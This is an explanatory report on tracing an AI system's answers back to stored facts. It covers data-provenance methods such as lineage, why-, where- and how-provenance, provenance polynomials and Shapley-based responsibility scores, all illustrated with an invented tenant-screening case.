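# Tracing an AI system's answer to the stored facts behind it

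## What an AI system's answer can rest on

A grounded AI system consults a store of facts when it answers a question, instead of relying only on what its model learned in training. The store may be a database, a collection of documents or a knowledge graph, which holds statements of the form subject, relation, object. A stored fact is any identifiable item in the store, whether a database row, a graph statement or a passage of text. People usually build such systems because a language model's knowledge is limited to what it learned in training. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that a model cannot answer from a client's files or yesterday's news if it never trained on them, and that it cannot show which passage supports an answer even when the answer is right.

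Data provenance is a field of database research that offers methods for recording which stored facts produced a query's result. The richer methods also record how those facts combined. According to Glavic's *Data Provenance* (2021), the field began in the late 1990s, apart from some isolated earlier work. Some of the early motivation came from biologists who maintained databases of molecular sequences. Buneman and Tan recall in *Data Provenance* (2018) that these biologists kept meticulous notes but still complained of losing track of where their data had come from, because it had passed through so many queries and manual corrections.

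Data provenance methods assume that a formal query produced the answer. In an AI system, a language model may have extracted the facts, written the query or composed the answer itself. Which of these steps the model performs determines whether data provenance can provide an attribution that an outsider can check.

### An example: the applicant Ana Ruiz

Take an invented case. A landlord asks a tenant-screening assistant whether the applicant Ana Ruiz has an unpaid court judgment, meaning a debt that a court has ordered her to pay and that she still owes. The assistant's store holds three relevant facts:

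- Fact *a*: an unpaid judgment names "A. Ruiz of Leeds".
- Fact *b*: software has matched that person to the applicant.
- Fact *c*: a data broker lists the applicant as having an unpaid judgment.

The answer is yes if *a* and *b* both hold, or if *c* holds:

yes ← (*a* and *b*) or *c*

A derivation is one way of reaching an answer from stored facts, and this answer has two. One connects the court's record to the applicant through the match, and the other uses the broker's listing alone. Fact *a* doesn't support the answer without *b*, since more than one person in Leeds could appear in a court register as A. Ruiz. A program, not a clerk, produced fact *b* by inference, and it may have matched the record to the wrong woman.

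### Running a query over a database or knowledge graph

In this design the answer is the output of a query. The user asks a question in ordinary language, a language model translates it into a formal query, and a database engine runs the query over the stored facts. For relational databases, which keep their data in tables, the query language is SQL and researchers call the translation text-to-SQL. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants the number of orders in 2023. The model has to turn "how many" into a count and "in 2023" into a condition on the year column, and the engine then counts the orders. The model's role can end once it has written the query, although some systems also show it the result so that it can repair the query.

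Names often cause errors. The model must convert a word such as "John" into the exact string that the database holds, and choose between columns when "name" could mean an actor's or a director's. In the Ruiz case, a query that searches the court table for "Ana Ruiz" returns nothing, because the court wrote "A. Ruiz of Leeds", while a query for every Ruiz in Leeds may return too many records. On BIRD, a benchmark of 12,751 questions over 95 real-world databases, the best published test result that Dave and colleagues report is 81.67 per cent, so that system's query returned the wrong result nearly one time in five. That is a poor rate for decisions about housing, but an auditor who knows SQL can read the faulty query, see what it searched for and run it again.

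Knowledge graphs work in much the same way, usually with a query language called SPARQL. Someone has to fill the graph first, however, and a language model can do that too. El Amrani and Galárraga (2026), in *GraphRAGProv*, describe a system in which a language model extracts statements from documents and later writes the query, while a graph database computes the answer. They examined 400 benchmark questions. The model had access to the expected answers, so the results are no measure of how it would fare on new questions, but the individual failures are instructive:

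- For a question about the home country of a film's director, the system correctly returned India. Its evidence was a passage in which "Indian" described the film and not the director.
- For a question about when a game's publisher ceased operating, the query returned the correct year without ever establishing that the company had published the game.
- For a question about when a man's father was born, the graph contained both the family relation and the birth date, but under two different identifiers for the father. The query could not connect them and came back empty.

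In the case of the missing birth date, the software failed to recognise that two records described the same person. The danger in fact *b* is the opposite error, a false match that would treat two people as one. In both cases the engine computes correctly from what it has.

### Retrieving passages for a language model

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. Software splits the documents into passages and indexes them before any question arrives. The system may rephrase a question before searching the index. It then selects among the results and gives the selection to the model along with the question.

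The model always writes the final answer, and designers can give it nearly all the earlier steps too. Tang and colleagues survey systems in which a language model decides where to cut a document, writes questions that the document might answer so that a search will find it, or drafts a hypothetical answer and searches for text resembling the draft. RAPTOR, a well-known method, summarises clusters of passages, then summarises the summaries, and retrieves from the resulting tree. The answering model may then receive a summary instead of a stored fact. Other systems ask the model whether it already knows the answer and search only if it does not, so some answers rest on no stored fact. A bad decision about whether to search, or how to phrase the search, produces a weaker answer "with no trace of where it was lost", as Tang and colleagues put it.

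In a pipeline, a designer fixes the order of steps, whereas in an agent the model chooses at run time whether to search, what to search for and how often. Nobody can therefore list the steps behind an agent's answer unless the system logged them as they happened.

Suppose the screening assistant works this way. It retrieves the judgment (*a*), the match (*b*) and the broker's entry (*c*), and the model writes that Ana Ruiz has an unpaid judgment. No engine applied the rule. The model may have combined *a* with *b*, relied on *c*, or gone straight from *a* to the conclusion because the surname fitted. It may also have drawn on parametric memory, which is what it learned in training. The pipeline described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes an instruction to cite a source for each claim, but the model writes those citations too, so they can also be wrong.

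Having a graph in the store does not by itself change any of this. Microsoft's GraphRAG builds a knowledge graph from documents and uses it to choose what the model reads, but the model still writes the answer. El Amrani and Galárraga point out that a path retrieved from such a graph may show what evidence the model had available without showing how it reached the value it returned.

### Feeding a logic program from a neural network

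A logic program derives new facts from given ones by explicit rules. In Datalog, a language for such programs, a fact might be that Ann is a parent of Bob, and a rule might be that every parent is an ancestor. The engine applies the rules until no new fact follows, as *Cache the Knowledge, Not Just the Prompt* (2026) explains. Researchers have combined logic programs with neural networks. The network turns raw input, such as an image, into facts with probabilities, and the program derives new facts from them. *Scallop* (2023) introduced an extension of Datalog for this purpose.

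Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues (2025), in *Lobster*, work through a task called Pathfinder, where the system must decide whether dashed lines connect two dots in an image. The steps are these:

1. The software lays a grid over the image.
2. A neural network estimates, for each pair of neighbouring cells, the probability that a dashed line joins them. It might give 0.97 for cells 0 and 1.
3. A rule declares that a path runs from x to y if a line joins them directly, or if a path runs from x to some cell z and a line joins z to y.
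4. The program answers yes if a path connects the two dots, and it computes the answer's probability from the lines that make up the path.

The combined system reached 87.42 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.40 per cent for a purely neural one. On a harder version of the task, the scores were 89.46 and 49.80 per cent. The network handles perception, which rules do very poorly, and the program chains together many small steps.

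Pathfinder uses no language model, but one can supply the facts or write the rules. *Logic-Guided Data Extraction with Answer Set Programming and Large Language Models* (2026) gives a language model a text and a type of fact to look for, and the model returns candidate facts for a logic program. *DatalogBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests rule writing. It gave six models 136 tasks of turning a plain-language question into a Datalog program, and the best combination of model and prompt got 75.7 per cent exactly right. When the models received the question without further help, most failures came at compile time, which is safer for an applicant because a program that does not compile cannot produce a false finding against her.

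The Ruiz rule is already a small logic program. A matching model would supply *b* with some probability, and the engine would combine it with *a*. Anyone with the facts and rules can repeat the computation, as with a database query. The doubtful steps are the earlier ones, extracting the facts and writing the rules, whereas in RAG the doubtful step is producing the answer. For data provenance, this difference matters most.

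### Three meanings of provenance

The word provenance is ambiguous. It can mean the history of a data item: who made it, when and from what. The standard vocabulary for such histories is *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. It describes entities (things such as files or database entries), activities that use and generate entities, and agents who bear some responsibility for them. The broker's listing of Ana Ruiz would be an entity, compiling the list on a certain date would be an activity, and the broker would be an agent. If the broker copied the listing from the court register, a "was derived from" relation would link the listing to the register's entry.

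W3C uses "derivation" here to mean making one entity from another in any way, which is broader than the word's meaning in the Ruiz example. The standard has no rule for when a derivation exists, so whoever writes the record has to judge. For example, if a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, the painting does not derive from that paint, although the painter's work used it. The documentation of prov, a Python library for the standard, describes a record as someone's account of what happened, and two people may file conflicting accounts that are both valid. A record in which the broker names a court as its source therefore shows only that the broker claims the court was its source.

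Provenance can also mean the derivation of one particular answer from stored facts. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) surveys provenance in this sense, as the relationship between the data in the source and the data in a query's output. Software can compute this relationship, without anyone having to assert it, because each operation in a query language has an exact meaning. *A survey on provenance* (Herschel, Diestelkämper and Ben Lahmar, 2017) arranges the types of provenance in a hierarchy by how much they require of the process. At one end, general metadata can describe any process, such as the supply chain of a beef lasagne. At the other, data provenance follows individual items through each operation and typically needs structured data and a query language with clear semantics, neither of which is present when a language model composes a paragraph.

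One could call the distinction between a fact's history and an answer's derivation artificial, and Buneman and Tan are right that no sharp line separates the two. They dislike labels for the distinction such as "coarse-grained" and "fine-grained", and observe that PROV can express some basic database provenance and that database formalisms can be used in wider settings. In the Ana Ruiz example, the history of fact *b* is itself a computation, which one could trace in the same way as the answer.

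The remaining meaning concerns the model's training data. Silvello (2026), in *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, considers training datasets impossible to cite in practice. Some methods estimate which training items contributed to an output, but they require a lot of computation and give only approximate results. Silvello thinks the problem can realistically be tackled only for open models with documented training data. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, add that these methods do not apply to text the user supplies with the question, because that text was never in the training data.

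In this report, "provenance" on its own means how one answer was derived from stored facts. The report discusses a fact's own history where it affects whether to believe the fact or whom to ask about it, and training data only because a model may have written something from parametric memory (what it learned in training) rather than from the stored facts.

### Four questions for an accountable system

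If the assistant answers yes and Ana Ruiz loses the flat, she or an auditor will want to know which facts the system used, whether the answer would change without them, whether they are true, and who can have them corrected.

A list of facts shows which ones the system used, but not how it combined them. In an example from Glavic, a query returns the names of all students and teachers who drink more than one cup of coffee a day, without duplicates. A student and a teacher called Peter both qualify, so the result "Peter" comes from two rows, and deleting the student's row leaves "Peter" in the result. Predicting the effect of a deletion therefore requires knowing how the rows combined, which is recorded in a provenance polynomial, an algebraic expression over the identifiers of the facts. Ana Ruiz is in a worse position than the list {*a*, *b*, *c*} suggests, because removing any one of her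 three facts leaves the answer at yes.

A sound computation can use false facts. The court may well have entered a judgment against A. Ruiz of Leeds, so that *a* is true, while *b* attaches it to the wrong person. If the broker built its list from the same register with similar matching software, then *c* repeats the mistake in *b*, and two apparently independent reasons for refusing her are one error counted twice. The history of these facts can reveal the shared error, which the derivation alone cannot do because it takes the stored facts as given.

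The court can correct *a*, whoever runs the matching software can correct *b*, and the broker can correct *c*. PROV has terms for responsibility, including delegation, where one agent acts for another who keeps some of the responsibility. A screening company, for example, might keep some responsibility for matching done by a contractor. Naming a responsible agent does not oblige that agent to act. If Ana Ruiz persuades the company to withdraw the match but never learns of the broker, the assistant will go on answering yes.

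## Recording which facts produced an answer and how they combined

Database researchers have defined four kinds of record for an answer: lineage, why-provenance, where-provenance and how-provenance. The facts about Ana Ruiz, laid out as a database would hold them, with invented amounts added, show how these differ:

| Table | Row | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Court | A. Ruiz of Leeds, unpaid, £900 | *a* |
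| Match | A. Ruiz of Leeds is Ana Ruiz | *b* |
| Broker | Ana Ruiz, unpaid, £900 | *c* |

The query looks for applicants with an unpaid judgment. It joins the court table to the match table, pairing rows that match on the name the court used, and adds whatever the broker lists.

### Lineage and witnesses

The lineage of an answer is the set of all stored facts that contributed to it, here {*a*, *b*, *c*}. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) gives an example of two answers with the same lineage, facts *r* and *s*, even though the query can obtain one from *r* alone and the other from *s* alone. Someone who distrusts *r* has reason to doubt only the answer that needs *r*, but the lineage does not show which answer that is. Green and colleagues credit lineage to work by Cui, Widom and Wiener (2000) on data warehouses, which are databases assembled from other databases.

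*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) introduced why-provenance, which keeps the grouping that lineage drops. It defines a witness as a set of stored facts sufficient to produce the answer. Both {*a*, *b*} and {*c*} are witnesses to the finding against Ana Ruiz. Any larger set that contains either of them is also a witness, so the full list is too long to be useful in practice. Her three facts alone give five witnesses, and each unrelated fact in the store doubles the number, so ten unrelated facts bring it to 5,120.

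Why-provenance therefore lists only the sets of facts that the query combines, {*a*, *b*} and {*c*}. This loses nothing for a query like this one, since every other witness contains one of those two sets. Both are minimal witnesses, meaning that if any fact were removed, the remaining facts would no longer produce the answer. Green and colleagues, however, use "why-provenance" for what most later authors call lineage.

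### The cell a value came from

Suppose the assistant also reports the amount owed, £900. Where-provenance, which Buneman and colleagues defined alongside why-provenance, identifies the cells from which the query copied a value, where a cell is one column of one row. For the £900, these are the amount in *a* and the amount in *c*. Lineage and why-provenance identify only whole rows, so where-provenance is more useful to a clerk who has to correct a wrong figure.

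Where-provenance would be a poor guide for Ana Ruiz, however. The where-provenance of the £900 omits *b*, the match that attributes somebody else's debt to her, because the match supplied no part of the amount. A citation can correctly identify a figure's source without showing why the figure is in the answer.

Where-provenance also depends on how the programmer wrote the query. Cheney and colleagues use a travel database in which the agency name "HarborCruz" appears in both a table of agencies and a table of tours. A query for agencies with boat tours matches the names in the two tables, so it can return the name from either one. The answer is the same either way, but the recorded cell is in whichever table the query took the name from.

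### The provenance polynomial

How-provenance uses a provenance polynomial to record how the facts combined. Multiplication joins facts that were used together, and addition separates alternative derivations, so the finding against Ana Ruiz has the polynomial *ab* + *c*.

The polynomial records the same combinations of facts as why-provenance, but also shows when a fact is used more than once. In the travel database, a query finds every city where tours are offered, assuming that each agency runs tours in its home city. One result pairs San Francisco with the telephone number of an agency called BayTours. Let *t* be the agency's row and *u* the row for its cable-car tour. Cheney and colleagues give the polynomial for this result as *t*² + *tu*. The term *t*² means the query can use the agency's row twice, for its home city and for its telephone number, and *tu* means it can use that row once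 together with the tour's row. Why-provenance reduces this to {*t*} and {*t*, *u*}, which doesn't show that the query can use *t* twice.

Green and colleagues arrived at polynomials by noticing that four existing methods did nearly the same arithmetic. The methods dealt with rows that might or might not exist, rows with probabilities, rows with duplicates, and lineage. Each had one operation for facts used together and another for alternatives. The algebra that covers all four is a commutative semiring: a set with an addition, a multiplication and two special elements, 0 and 1, that obey these laws:

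- Addition: *x* + *y* = *y* + *x*, (*x* + *y*) + *z* = *x* + (*y* + *z*), and *x* + 0 = *x*.
- Multiplication: *xy* = *yx*, (*xy*)*z* = *x*(*yz*), and 1*x* = *x*.
- Both together: *x*(*y* + *z*) = *xy* + *xz*, and 0*x* = 0.

The annotations need not support subtraction or division. The laws they must satisfy come from how databases run queries. An engine speeds up a query by rearranging it, for example by swapping the order of two joins or by joining a table to a union piece by piece. Green and colleagues proved that the standard rearrangements remain valid for annotated tables exactly when the annotations form a commutative semiring, so the engine can make these rearrangements without changing the polynomial. The laws *x* + *x* = *x* and *xx* = *x* are deliberately left out because they fail when duplicates count.

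Each stored fact starts with its own identifier as its annotation, and a row that is not in the table has annotation 0. Each operation then has a rule:

| Operation | Effect on the table | Annotation of a resulting row |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | keeps rows that meet a condition | the old annotation times 1 if the row meets it, times 0 if not |
| Join | combines matching rows of two tables | the product of the two annotations |
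| Union | merges two tables | the sum of the row's annotations in the two tables |
| Projection | drops columns | the sum over all rows that have become identical |

For Ana Ruiz the computation runs as follows:

1. Selecting the unpaid judgments from the court table gives her row the annotation *a* · 1 = *a*. A paid judgment would get 0 and disappear.
2. Joining the result to the match table combines *a* with *b* and gives *ab*.
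3. Projection drops every column except the applicant's name. Only one row yields "Ana Ruiz", so the annotation stays *ab*. If the register held a second unpaid judgment *d* against the same A. Ruiz, two rows would collapse into one with the annotation *ab* + *db*.
4. Selection and projection on the broker's table give *c*.
5. The union of the two results has the annotation *ab* + *c*.

Where-provenance does not fit these rules because they attach one annotation to a whole row, whereas where-provenance concerns single cells. Suppose a table has one row, with the number 1 in both column A and column B. One query returns the table unchanged, and another swaps the column names. Both queries output the same row with the same annotation in every semiring, because renaming columns doesn't change a row's annotation. But the value under A came from column A in the first query and from column B in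 the second, so no calculation on the annotation can recover the source cell. Software has to track cells separately. *Where-Provenance*, a documentation page for the PostgreSQL extension ProvSQL, describes a mode that does this and is off by default.

### Evaluating one polynomial for different purposes

To find out what happens if the screening company withdraws the match, set *b* to 0:

*a* · 0 + *c* = *c*

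The answer remains, and the remaining term shows that the broker's listing is the reason. Setting both *b* and *c* to 0 leaves 0, so the answer disappears. Before contesting anything, Ana Ruiz could have learned from this that she needed two corrections.

Zero is only one of the values that an auditor can put in. The same polynomial answers other questions if addition and multiplication take on other meanings:

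| Question about *ab* + *c* | Addition | Multiplication | Values of *a*, *b*, *c* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer still yes if the match is false? | or | and | true, false, true | true |
| How many derivations are there? | ordinary sum | ordinary product | 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| What access level does a reader need to see one whole derivation? | the lower level | the higher level | 0 (public), 1 (staff), 2 (restricted) | 1 (staff) |
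| What is the least it costs to check one whole derivation? | the smaller cost | the sum of the costs | £10, £40, £5 | £5 |

*Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (Bourgaux, Ozaki and Peñaloza, 2023) lists trust levels among the annotations that researchers handle with semirings. Lineage and why-provenance can be handled the same way, so software can compute both from a stored provenance polynomial.

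Green and colleagues proved that, for any query built from the operations above, substituting values into the polynomial gives the same result as annotating the stored facts with those values and rerunning the query. They check this on the polynomial 2*r*² + *rs*. If the store holds five copies of *r* and one of *s*, the polynomial equals 2 · 25 + 5 · 1 = 55, and the query run over the duplicated rows also returns 55 copies of the answer.

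Auditors often ask questions that nobody anticipated when the system gave its answer. Suppose a regulator finds a year later that one broker's listings were unreliable. If the company has kept the polynomials, the auditor can set every fact from that broker to 0 and see which refusals no longer have a derivation, without running any queries. If the company had kept only the lineage, the auditor could identify the refusals that involved the broker, but these would include applicants whom other evidence would have ruled out anyway.

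The polynomials have to exist by then. Cheney and colleagues distinguish an eager approach, which carries annotations along while the query runs, from a lazy one, which works out the provenance on request from the query, its output and the source data. The lazy approach adds no work to the original query, but it fails if the source data is no longer available. A broker's list changes constantly, so unless the company keeps old versions of its store, a lazy method applied a year after the refusal would examine a different list from the one that led to the refusal.

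Even a complete polynomial covers only the facts that were in the store when the query ran. It shows the effect of removing those facts or assigning them new values, but not of adding a fact. If a second broker starts to list Ana Ruiz, somebody has to rerun the query to find the new derivation.

### Two queries with the same answers

One query returns applicants whom the broker lists. A second query returns the same applicants, together with any whom the broker lists and who share a surname with someone in the court register. The added condition is redundant because anyone who meets it also meets the first, so the two queries give the same answers on every possible store. Yet the polynomial for Ana Ruiz is *c* under the first query and *c* + *ac* under the second.

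Lineage also differs, since it is {*c*} for one query and {*a*, *c*} for the other. Why-provenance differs as well, because the second query adds the set {*a*, *c*}. The minimal witness is {*c*} for both. According to Cheney and colleagues, Buneman and colleagues showed that equivalent queries always have the same minimal witnesses. Algebraically, minimal witnesses obey an extra law called absorption, *x* + *xy* = *x*, which reduces *c* + *ac* to *c*.

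This is a problem for any system in which a language model writes the query, because the model may write different queries for the same question on different days. An auditor comparing the polynomials would then see a court record involved on Tuesday and not on Monday, although the stored facts had not changed. A clumsy query alone can double the count of derivations, so the count is a bad measure of how well the evidence supports an answer. Minimal witnesses are the safer basis for deciding which facts an answer needs. The polynomial is still the better record of what the engine computed, and an auditor who suspects a badly written query will want to see the redundant term.

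An idea similar to minimal witnesses appeared earlier in AI. In 1986 Johan de Kleer described an assumption-based truth maintenance system, a program that works alongside a reasoning program and tracks which conclusions depend on which assumptions. It labels each conclusion with the minimal sets of assumptions from which the conclusion follows. With *a*, *b* and *c* as the assumptions, the label for the finding against Ana Ruiz would contain {*a*, *b*} and {*c*}, which are the minimal witnesses.

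The two methods differ, however, in how they handle contradictions. De Kleer's system removes a set from its labels once the reasoning program has found that set inconsistent. If the court's debtor was born in 1950 and the applicant in 1995, a reasoning program that had both dates could declare *a* and *b* incompatible, and the system would drop {*a*, *b*} from the label. A query made of selections, joins, unions and projections has no such mechanism, so it would keep {*a*, *b*} unless its author had included a comparison of birth dates.

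Green and colleagues built on annotated databases, and they acknowledge AI research on constraint satisfaction, which had also used semirings, as similar in spirit. Provenance is also linked to another AI notion, the justification. In description logics, which are formal languages for stating conceptual knowledge, a justification is a minimal set of statements from which a conclusion follows. Bourgaux and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, the justifications are enough to compute the form of provenance that obeys absorption. Database and AI researchers therefore share the idea behind a minimal witness, although they reached it from different problems.

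### Answers that rest on missing facts

Ana Ruiz wants to read "no judgment found". In that case, the rules so far give the finding "unpaid judgment" the annotation 0. Every applicant with a clean record gets the same annotation, so it doesn't explain her result. The queries so far are also monotone, which means that adding a fact can create an answer but never remove one. But a single new fact can overturn "no judgment found", and a semiring has no subtraction to express that.

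One remedy is to add a subtraction, usually called monus and written ⊖. *Computing How-Provenance for SPARQL Queries via Query Rewriting* (Hernández, Galárraga and Hose, 2021) uses a version made for knowledge graphs. For whole numbers, *x* ⊖ *y* equals *x* if *y* is 0, and equals 0 otherwise. The paper's example queries a small graph for winners of the Nobel Prize in Literature who are not novelists. Gabriela Mistral gets the expression *m* ⊖ 0, where *m* is the statement that she won the prize. This equals *m*, so she is an answer. Olga Tokarczuk gets *t* ⊖ *n*, where *t* is the statement that she won the prize and *n* is the statement that she is a novelist. This equals 0 while *n* is in the graph, so she is not an answer, but deleting *n* would make her one.

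Subtraction can be defined in more than one way. Removing one copy of a row from three leaves two in ordinary arithmetic, but none under this all-or-nothing rule. *ProvSQL* (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025) also uses the all-or-nothing rule, because ordinary subtraction makes the provenance intractable to compute.

For the screening assistant, let *p* be the fact that Ana Ruiz has applied. A query for applicants without a judgment gives her the expression *p* ⊖ (*ab* + *c*). With every fact present, this equals 0, so the results leave her out. Withdrawing the match leaves *p* ⊖ *c*, which is still 0. If the broker's listing, *c*, is also withdrawn, the expression becomes *p* ⊖ 0 and the results include her. This works well while the damaging facts are still in the store. But an applicant who never had any damaging facts gets *p* ⊖ 0 from the start. That expression shows that he applied, but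 it doesn't identify any of the missing facts that would have counted against him.

Erich Grädel and Val Tannen keep that information by giving each fact two symbols, or tokens. A positive token records that the fact holds and a negative token that it does not. To explain why a claim is false, one writes out its negation, pushes every "not" inward until it applies to single facts, and computes the polynomial of the result. The negation of "(*a* and *b*) or *c*" is "(not *a* or not *b*) and not *c*". With ¬*a* as the negative token for *a*, the polynomial is

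(¬*a* + ¬*b*) · ¬*c*

Suppose the company withdraws the match and the broker deletes its entry, while the court's record against A. Ruiz of Leeds correctly remains. Since *a* still holds, ¬*a* is 0, and the expression reduces to ¬*b* · ¬*c*. Ana Ruiz is clear because nothing connects the court's record to her and the broker does not list her. A landlord who doubted the answer would know to check whether either of those had changed.

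*EVERGREEN* (Lee, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to summaries that a language model writes from many records, such as restaurant reviews. The system turns a claim like "no reviewers mention vegan options" into a query, and a language model judges each review. If the claim is false, one review that mentions vegan options is enough to explain why. If it is true, the explanation is the product of the negative tokens of all the reviews, because any review left out might have mentioned them. To save money, the system can stop early and estimate the answer from a sample. It then cites only the reviews in that sample, so the reader gets only part of the evidence.

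With a strong model, Evergreen's verdicts reached an F1 score of 0.94 on a benchmark of 32 claims. (F1 combines the rates of false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect.) The algebra guarantees that the tokens combine correctly, but a token can still be wrong if the model misreads the review behind it.

Lee and colleagues also have a fixed list of reviews, an advantage the screening company lacks. Each of their negative tokens belongs to an existing review that fails a test. In the Ruiz case, the negative tokens stand for missing rows, and the number of possible rows has no natural limit because a judgment might be under a maiden name, a misspelling or an old address. If the assistant searches for the wrong form of her name, its explanation will correctly report that no row exists under that form, even if a judgment is stored under another. Absence from the store also doesn't establish that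 no court has entered a judgment, because that depends on how complete the company's copy of the register is, which can't be determined from a record of the query.

### Rules that refer to themselves

Matching software often links records in chains. The court's debtor resembles the holder of an old electricity account, the account holder resembles the applicant, and the software concludes that all three are one person. Two Datalog rules express this:

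same(x, y) ← match(x, y)

same(x, y) ← same(x, z) and same(z, y)

The second rule is recursive, since it uses "same" to define "same". Let *m* be a direct match between debtor and applicant, *n* the match between debtor and account holder, and *q* the match between account holder and applicant. The conclusion that debtor and applicant are the same person then has the polynomial *m* + *nq*, and the recursion has not yet caused a problem.

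Now suppose the software has also recorded, harmlessly, that the account holder matches herself. Call this fact *s*. The conclusion that she is the same person as herself follows directly from *s*, or from combining that very conclusion with itself. If *v* stands for its provenance, then

*v* = *s* + *v*²

Replacing *v* on the right by the whole right-hand side, again and again, produces a series that Green and colleagues work out:

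*v* = *s* + *s*² + 2*s*³ + 5*s*⁴ + 14*s*⁵ + …

The coefficient of *s*³ is 2 because there are two ways to combine three uses of *s* in pairs, (*ss*)*s* and *s*(*ss*). The series has infinitely many terms, so it can't be written as a polynomial. Green and colleagues therefore extend the framework to infinite sums, but the extended framework works only for semirings where such sums have a value. They also give an algorithm that detects which answers have a polynomial, and another that computes the coefficient of any term when the sum is infinite.

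The loop's effect depends on what is being computed. The number of derivations is infinite, which doesn't help an auditor, but the truth value is "true" and the only minimal witness is {*s*}. Loops can be ignored in any semiring that obeys absorption, because cutting the loop out of a derivation leaves a shorter one that needs no additional facts, and absorption then eliminates the longer one. This applies to minimal witnesses, access levels and minimum costs.

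Researchers have not settled on one definition for the other semirings. Bourgaux, Bourhis and colleagues (2022) find infinite counts neither natural nor informative, and compare several alternatives in *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog*. One counts only derivations in which no conclusion depends on itself. Another counts only the derivations with the fewest levels of rules, which are the ones that the Datalog engine Soufflé stores.

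The alternatives can produce different records even without a loop. The direct match *m* takes one level of rule application, while the chain through the electricity account takes two. An engine that keeps only the shallowest derivations would record *m* and discard *nq*. That is reasonable for a programmer who wants a short explanation while debugging, but it makes the deletion test unreliable. Setting *m* to 0 in the stored record gives 0, which wrongly implies that Ana Ruiz would no longer be linked to the debtor if the direct match were withdrawn. The chain would still link them. Excluding only the derivations that loop would keep *m* + *nq* and give the right result. Ana Ruiz's lawyer needs to know which derivations the engine discarded before relying on such a record.

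## Scoring how much each fact contributed

The polynomial *ab* + *c* lists the derivations of the finding against Ana Ruiz, but it doesn't rank the facts. A ranking is unnecessary for three facts, but many answers depend on far more. In *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010) query a film database for the genres of films directed by anyone called Burton. A user thinking of Tim Burton would be surprised to find Music and Musical among the results, and the lineage of those two answers contains 137 facts. Their score ranks three different directors called Burton joint first for Musical, so the user can see that the query mixed up people with the same surname.

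### Four scores for one answer

A fact is a counterfactual cause of an answer if removing that fact alone makes the answer disappear. Researchers run similar removal tests on language models. None of Ana Ruiz's three facts is a counterfactual cause, because the answer stays yes whichever one is removed. The court, the matching company and the broker could each correctly say that withdrawing their own fact would not have changed the answer.

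Meliou and colleagues get around this by letting other facts go first. A contingency set for a fact is a set of other facts whose removal leaves the answer in place but makes it depend on that fact. The fact's responsibility is

1 / (1 + size of its smallest contingency set)

or 0 if it has no contingency set. Removing *c* makes the answer depend on *a* and on *b*, and removing *a* makes it depend on *c*. One removal is enough each time, so all three facts have responsibility 1/2. The contingency set is more useful to Ana Ruiz than the number, because it identifies the other correction she needs.

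The tie looks odd, since *c* is sufficient on its own and *a* is not. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues, 2019) discusses a starker case, a graph with three separate routes between two points, made of one, two and three edges. Each edge becomes decisive only after two others are removed, one from each of the other routes, so all six edges have responsibility 1/3.

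They prefer the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing a team's earnings among its members. For facts, imagine an empty store that receives the facts one at a time in random order. In a query like this one, a fact's Shapley value is the probability that its arrival turns the answer from no to yes. Three facts can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Fact that turns the answer to yes |
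|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | *b* |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | *c* |
| *b*, *a*, *c* | *a* |
| *b*, *c*, *a* | *c* |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | *c* |
| *c*, *b*, *a* | *c* |

So *c* has a Shapley value of 4/6, or 2/3, while *a* and *b* have 1/6 each. In the graph, the single-edge route gets 35/60, each edge of the two-edge route gets 8/60, and each edge of the longest route gets 3/60.

The Banzhaf value ignores order. It is the proportion of subsets of the other facts for which adding this fact turns no into yes. Each of Ana Ruiz's facts has four such subsets to check:

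| Fact | Subsets that it turns from no to yes | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | {*b*} | 1/4 |
| *b* | {*a*} | 1/4 |
| *c* | the empty set, {*a*}, {*b*} | 3/4 |

Livshits and colleagues show that a fact's Banzhaf value equals its causal effect. If every other fact is present with probability one half, the answer is certainly yes with *c* in the store. Without *c*, the probability of yes is 1/4, the chance that *a* and *b* are both present. The difference, 3/4, is the causal effect of *c*. A Banzhaf value measures how often a fact is decisive, not its share of a total, so the values need not add up to 1 (here they add up to 5/4).

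The Shapley and Banzhaf values are both weighted sums over the subsets *E* of the other facts. If there are *n* facts in total, the Shapley value gives each subset the weight |*E*|! (*n* − |*E*| − 1)! / *n*!, and the Banzhaf value gives every subset the weight 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

All four scores depend only on which subsets of the stored facts produce a yes answer. Amarilli and Capelli (2024), in *Tractable Circuits in Database Theory*, call this information Boolean provenance and point out that it treats the query as a black box. The scores are therefore the same whether a query produces *c* or the redundant *c* + *ac*, and *a* gets 0 in both cases.

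### Dividing blame like profit

Bertossi, Livshits and colleagues (2024), in *The Shapley Value in Database Management*, motivate such scores with a loan applicant who wants to know why the bank refused. An applicant may also want to know who is to blame. Suppose a tribunal awards Ana Ruiz £600 and splits the bill by Shapley value. The broker pays £400, and the court and the matching company pay £100 each. The argument for doing this would be:

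1. The facts jointly produced the finding, as a team jointly earns a profit.
2. Shapley proved that only one rule for dividing a profit meets a few reasonable conditions.
3. Shapley values are therefore the fair division of credit for the finding.
4. Whoever supplied a fact should bear that fact's share of the responsibility.

Livshits and colleagues rely on the uniqueness proof and the value's wide use in other fields, but concede that the case for one measure over another "is yet to be established". They measure contribution, so the tribunal would have to supply the fourth step itself.

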